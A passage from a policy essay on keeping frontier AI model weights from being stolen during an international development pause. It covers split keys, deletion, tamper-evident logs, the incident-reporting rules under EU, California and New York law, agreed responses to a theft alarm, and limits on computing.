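Requiring more holders makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. The next table assumes five holders, each with a 10 percent chance of having their share stolen during the pause and a 10 percent chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the holders can't recover it |
|---|---|---|
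| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The holders could be the developer, its government, an auditor and other parties to the pause. If three of five shares are needed, a rival government with one share cannot unlock the model alone or stop the others from unlocking it. It would also know about every authorised use it took part in. But the low figures for theft depend on the holders being independent. If all five keep their shares in the same kind of safe, one flaw in that design could expose them all.

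A split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once the key holders unlock the weights to run the model, a thief who controls the computer can copy them without the key.

### What safety researchers lose

Many supporters of a pause want time to study dangerous models, which researchers can't do while the models are in storage. Researchers could use weaker models instead, but some behaviour may appear only in the most capable ones. Studying a model's internal calculations is especially difficult because it requires direct access to the weights. It also produces large amounts of data that may reveal the weights, so a strict limit on outgoing data would keep much of that data inside the building.

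As a compromise, a small group could work on isolated computers in short, scheduled sessions and take out only brief written results. They would have to wait for approval before many experiments and could discuss their findings with fewer colleagues. If this halved their speed, a 36-month pause would yield only as much safety work on the withheld model as 18 months at full speed. The parties would have to decide whether cutting the chance of a theft from 14 to 3 percent is worth that loss.

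### Deletion

If nobody plans to study or use the model, the developer can delete it. The developer could retrain the model later if it kept the data and code, but that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a thief could steal the data and code instead.

The other parties would have trouble confirming the deletion. They can watch somebody destroy a drive but can't tell whether it held the last copy. An honest developer may not know either. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI belatedly discovered a running copy.

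If a developer deletes a model that someone has already stolen, the thief has the only copy. The developer can then no longer test what the model can do, prepare defences against it, or compare the original weights with those in a suspicious file. Before deleting the model, the developer should therefore save a hash of the weights file, any secret trigger phrases, and the model's answers to a large set of test questions. These would still let it recognise some stolen copies.

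### Keeping evidence for the whole pause

An independent custodian, such as an auditor or a public agency, could protect the logs from both an intruder and a developer that would prefer to forget an embarrassing incident. The custodian doesn't have to read the logs to show that nobody has changed them:

1. Every hour, the developer's software calculates a hash of the new log entries together with the previous hour's hash.
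2. The software sends this hash to the custodian, who records when it arrived.
3. Years later, investigators repeat the calculation on the stored logs. If anyone has changed or removed an entry, the hashes from that hour onwards will no longer match the custodian's.

Three years of hourly hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up less than a megabyte. They reveal nothing useful about the logs, so even a rival government could keep a set. But hashes can't restore a deleted entry, so the custodian should also hold encrypted copies of the logs. Those copies need protection because they describe the developer's network and staff, which would help a future thief. Neither the hashes nor the copies can expose an entry that was false when the software first recorded it.

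If the parties keep the logs from the entire pause, investigators could search them again each year, using what they had learned about thieves' methods since the last search. The parties should agree on the investigators' powers before the pause begins. More inspection isn't always safer, because each outsider with deep access is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

Some outside checks on developers are coming even without a pause. An Illinois law, SB 315, adds independent audits of developers' compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York has opened a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety plans. But an auditor can confirm that a developer follows its security plan without looking for a past theft, so a pause agreement would need to require that search explicitly.

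### What the law makes developers report

Three sets of rules already cover reports of stolen weights. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In the United States, the main state laws are *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act, amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

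| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theft of weights count by itself? | Yes | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the deadline starts | When the developer becomes aware, including of a reasonably likely theft | When it discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
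| Status in December 2026 | In place, but voluntary | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws also set a 24-hour deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The injury condition makes the two state laws nearly useless against a silent failure. In the 36-month example, the government that stole the model uses it for research, which injures nobody before that government finishes the dangerous system in month 27. Even if the developer watched the theft happen, it might have nothing to report under either law's provision on stolen weights. The first version of New York's act, as published by the New York State Senate, also covered theft without injury if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that replaced that version, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE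 Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU Code fits weight theft better. Its definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to stored weights, so a developer need not prove that anyone took a copy. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must also keep its incident documentation for at least five years, though this doesn't oblige it to keep all its access logs in case somebody later discovers a theft. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway.

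A signatory's security commitments last until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they can cover a model in storage. But the developer chooses which attackers it aims to stop. For attackers outside government, the European Commission has in mind roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND's strongest class of attacker has far greater resources. The developer must explain its choice in a report due before it puts the model on the market, so a model withheld from the start might never need one.

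All three duties begin only once the developer knows or reasonably suspects something. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 3 saves 12 days, but the victims of BRICKSTORM took an average of 393 days to notice the hackers. Under the Code, signatories should also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, but a careful spy would not appear in any of them. A developer that honestly believes its weights are safe can also say so. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, as does New York's.

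Under these rules, a company that searches less has less to report. A pause agreement could correct this by requiring a report every six months, whether or not the company has found anything. In it, the company would list where it had stored the weights, which records it had searched, which ones were missing, and how many staged thefts it had caught. The other parties could then judge how strongly the lack of a reported theft suggests that none occurred.

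### Agreeing on a response to suspicion

California's and New York's laws also don't require anyone to share these reports with the other developers or with a foreign government taking part in the pause. California's law lets officials pass them to the federal government and state agencies, and New York officials may share them with other government bodies. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. The governments would still need an agreement on what to tell each other.

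Without one, a weak alarm could end the pause. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has stolen the model and is using it. A monitoring tool then raises an alarm that occurs in 60 percent of cases with such a theft and 10 percent of cases without. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a theft rises to 24 percent. The government in the earlier example would then leave the pause, because its threshold is 20 percent.

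Now suppose the government has promised to wait 30 days for an investigation that would confirm 70 percent of real thefts. If the investigators find nothing, the chance of a theft falls to about 9 percent and the government stays in the pause. If there was a theft, waiting does little harm, because the state in the example needs 21 months to finish. But the government has to make the promise before the alarm, because once it suspects its rival, it will probably also suspect any proposal to wait.

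One possible set of rules would look like this:

| Evidence | Who is told | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that the developer can't explain within three days | The custodian and outside investigators | The pause continues, and nobody may delete records |
| A theft is plausible | An independent panel chosen by all the parties | The developer takes the model offline, and the investigators have 30 days to report |
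| A theft is more likely than not | All the governments in the pause | The pause tightens, with extra inspections and stricter limits on computing |
| Somebody is probably using the copy to build a more capable model | All the governments in the pause | They decide whether to end the pause, under rules they agreed on beforehand |

The panel should be independent because one of the parties may be the thief. If the developer told every government at the first suspicion, it could alert the thief, who might then hide the evidence or work faster.

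A government is less likely to leave the pause if it has the option of tightening it. In the earlier example, the government loses 4 if it stays while a rival exploits the model. If extra inspections and better defences cut that loss to 2, it should stay unless the chance of such a theft is above 33 percent. The parties would have to prepare these measures themselves. RAND's study of weight security does not cover how to limit the harm after a theft, and Clymer and colleagues note that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

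The parties should also plan for the pause to end. Plan A, the US–China proposal in *AI 2040*, would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country would find it hard to defend its sites there against the other, but could destroy its chips before losing them. If the agreement broke down, both would be left with smaller reserves of computing power, so a race would start more slowly. Neither government seems likely to accept this soon, but without some such limit, a single confirmed theft could turn the pause directly into a race.

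### Could admitting the risk restart a race?

Critics could object that planning for undetected theft makes the pause more likely to collapse. If a developer publicly estimates a 14 percent chance that its weights have been stolen, politicians who never liked the pause can quote the number. Each side may then prepare to resume development, notice the other's preparations, and treat them as proof of bad faith. By this argument, the parties would do better to express confidence and investigate quietly.

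The danger is real, especially if the estimate comes as a surprise in the third year. But if a government thinks its partners might be hiding a suspicion, it will be less reassured by their silence, and its private estimate may be worse than the one they would have published. A suspicion that leaked after years of reassurances would also do more damage.

If the parties publish a range of estimates for the risk of theft before the pause begins and update it every six months, the possibility of theft is a known condition of the agreement. The panel should keep any specific suspicion confidential until the investigators have reported, because it may point to a particular country. These steps won't convince a government that already wants to leave, but they give a government that wants to stay an answer to its critics.

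### Limits on computing and review dates

The parties can also limit the chips available to a thief, which reduces the harm from a theft they never discover. This is the most demanding measure, because it requires inspections and the cooperation of countries that make or own large numbers of chips. It also does little against a thief who only wants to use the stolen model for hacking.

Computing limits also affect how long the parties can safely wait before reviewing the pause. To be cautious, they could assume somebody stole the model on the first day. The state in the earlier example would need 48 months without a stolen model, or 120 if it had very few chips. Inspectors and governments together need 12 months to find and stop a secret project. The table shows when the parties would have to start looking.

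| Speed of the state's research with the stolen model | Latest start without computing limits | Latest start with computing limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | Month 28 | After the pause ends |
| 2 times as fast | Month 12 | After the pause ends |
| 5 times as fast | No date is early enough | Month 12 |

At double speed, for example, the state finishes in month 24 without computing limits, so the search has to start by month 12. At five times the speed, the state finishes in under 10 months, so the parties would have to search from the first day and respond faster than planned. With computing limits, they would have a year even at that speed.

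At each review, the parties could update these numbers with new evidence about algorithms, hidden chips and the model's usefulness for research. They also need to decide what happens if they can't agree. A pause that ends automatically gives each side a reason to prepare for a race as the date approaches, but one that continues automatically may outlast the assumptions that made it safe. As a compromise, the pause could continue for a few months under stricter inspection while they negotiate.

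### Can anyone keep a determined state out?

How much the parties should rely on secure storage depends partly on whether it can keep a leading state from stealing weights. Brundage thinks it can protect the most capable models if governments and companies build the necessary technology together. He doesn't propose to protect everything, and he expects many algorithmic secrets to leak. But those secrets are useful only with computing hardware, which governments can control more easily.

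In Brundage's picture of success, weights can leave a data centre only if several people approve the transfer, and well-funded teams repeatedly test the security by trying to break in. Equipment at both ends of every cable allows only certain kinds of data through and limits the daily volume, and anything unusual triggers a review. Guards protect the building, and nobody gets near the chips without several others watching. The developer can accept more inconvenience for more sensitive models. Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it.

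Some of the technology wasn't ready when he wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He gives priority to confidential computing, in which chips protect data even while processing it. Many experts considered it essential, but it didn't yet work for production-size models and hadn't been tested enough against serious attackers. He also wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared software that lets staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

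People who expect determined states to succeed can point to the long record of security failures that Brundage himself describes. Chinese hackers took millions of US security clearance applications, and the United States and Israel sabotaged a heavily protected Iranian uranium plant. Attackers have many routes and need to succeed only once. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, some thought SL3 could be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

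The two sides disagree mainly about what years of security work could achieve. They are closer about the present. Even Brundage doesn't expect companies to secure their model weights alone, because strict security slows research and no company can risk falling far behind. Clymer and colleagues likewise think that protection against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort.

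If Brundage is right, a pause could help produce the security it needs. When every leading developer has stopped, a company can slow down to protect its weights without losing ground to the others. Governments could use the time to build secure data centres where researchers continue to study withheld models. But the pause would be most vulnerable in its first years, while these were being built. Brundage's goal would also be harder to reach during a pause, because a state that can't get enough chips or expertise to recreate the model may consider even a very expensive theft worthwhile.

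If the pessimists are right, the safest time to pause is before anyone trains the dangerous model. Once it exists, developers could delete it or keep it offline, but the parties should still assume that a leading state may have a copy. They would then depend mainly on computing limits and early reviews. Better security could still keep criminals and weaker states from getting copies. A leading state that had stolen the model would also have its own reasons to keep it from them.

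Nobody can settle this argument before a pause has to begin, and some measures take longer to prepare than others. A developer can remove spare copies, preserve its logs and store a model offline within weeks or months, but secure data centres and international chip inspections could take years. A pause that started in 2027 would probably have to rely on the quick measures first, with early review dates and fewer people allowed to run the withheld models.
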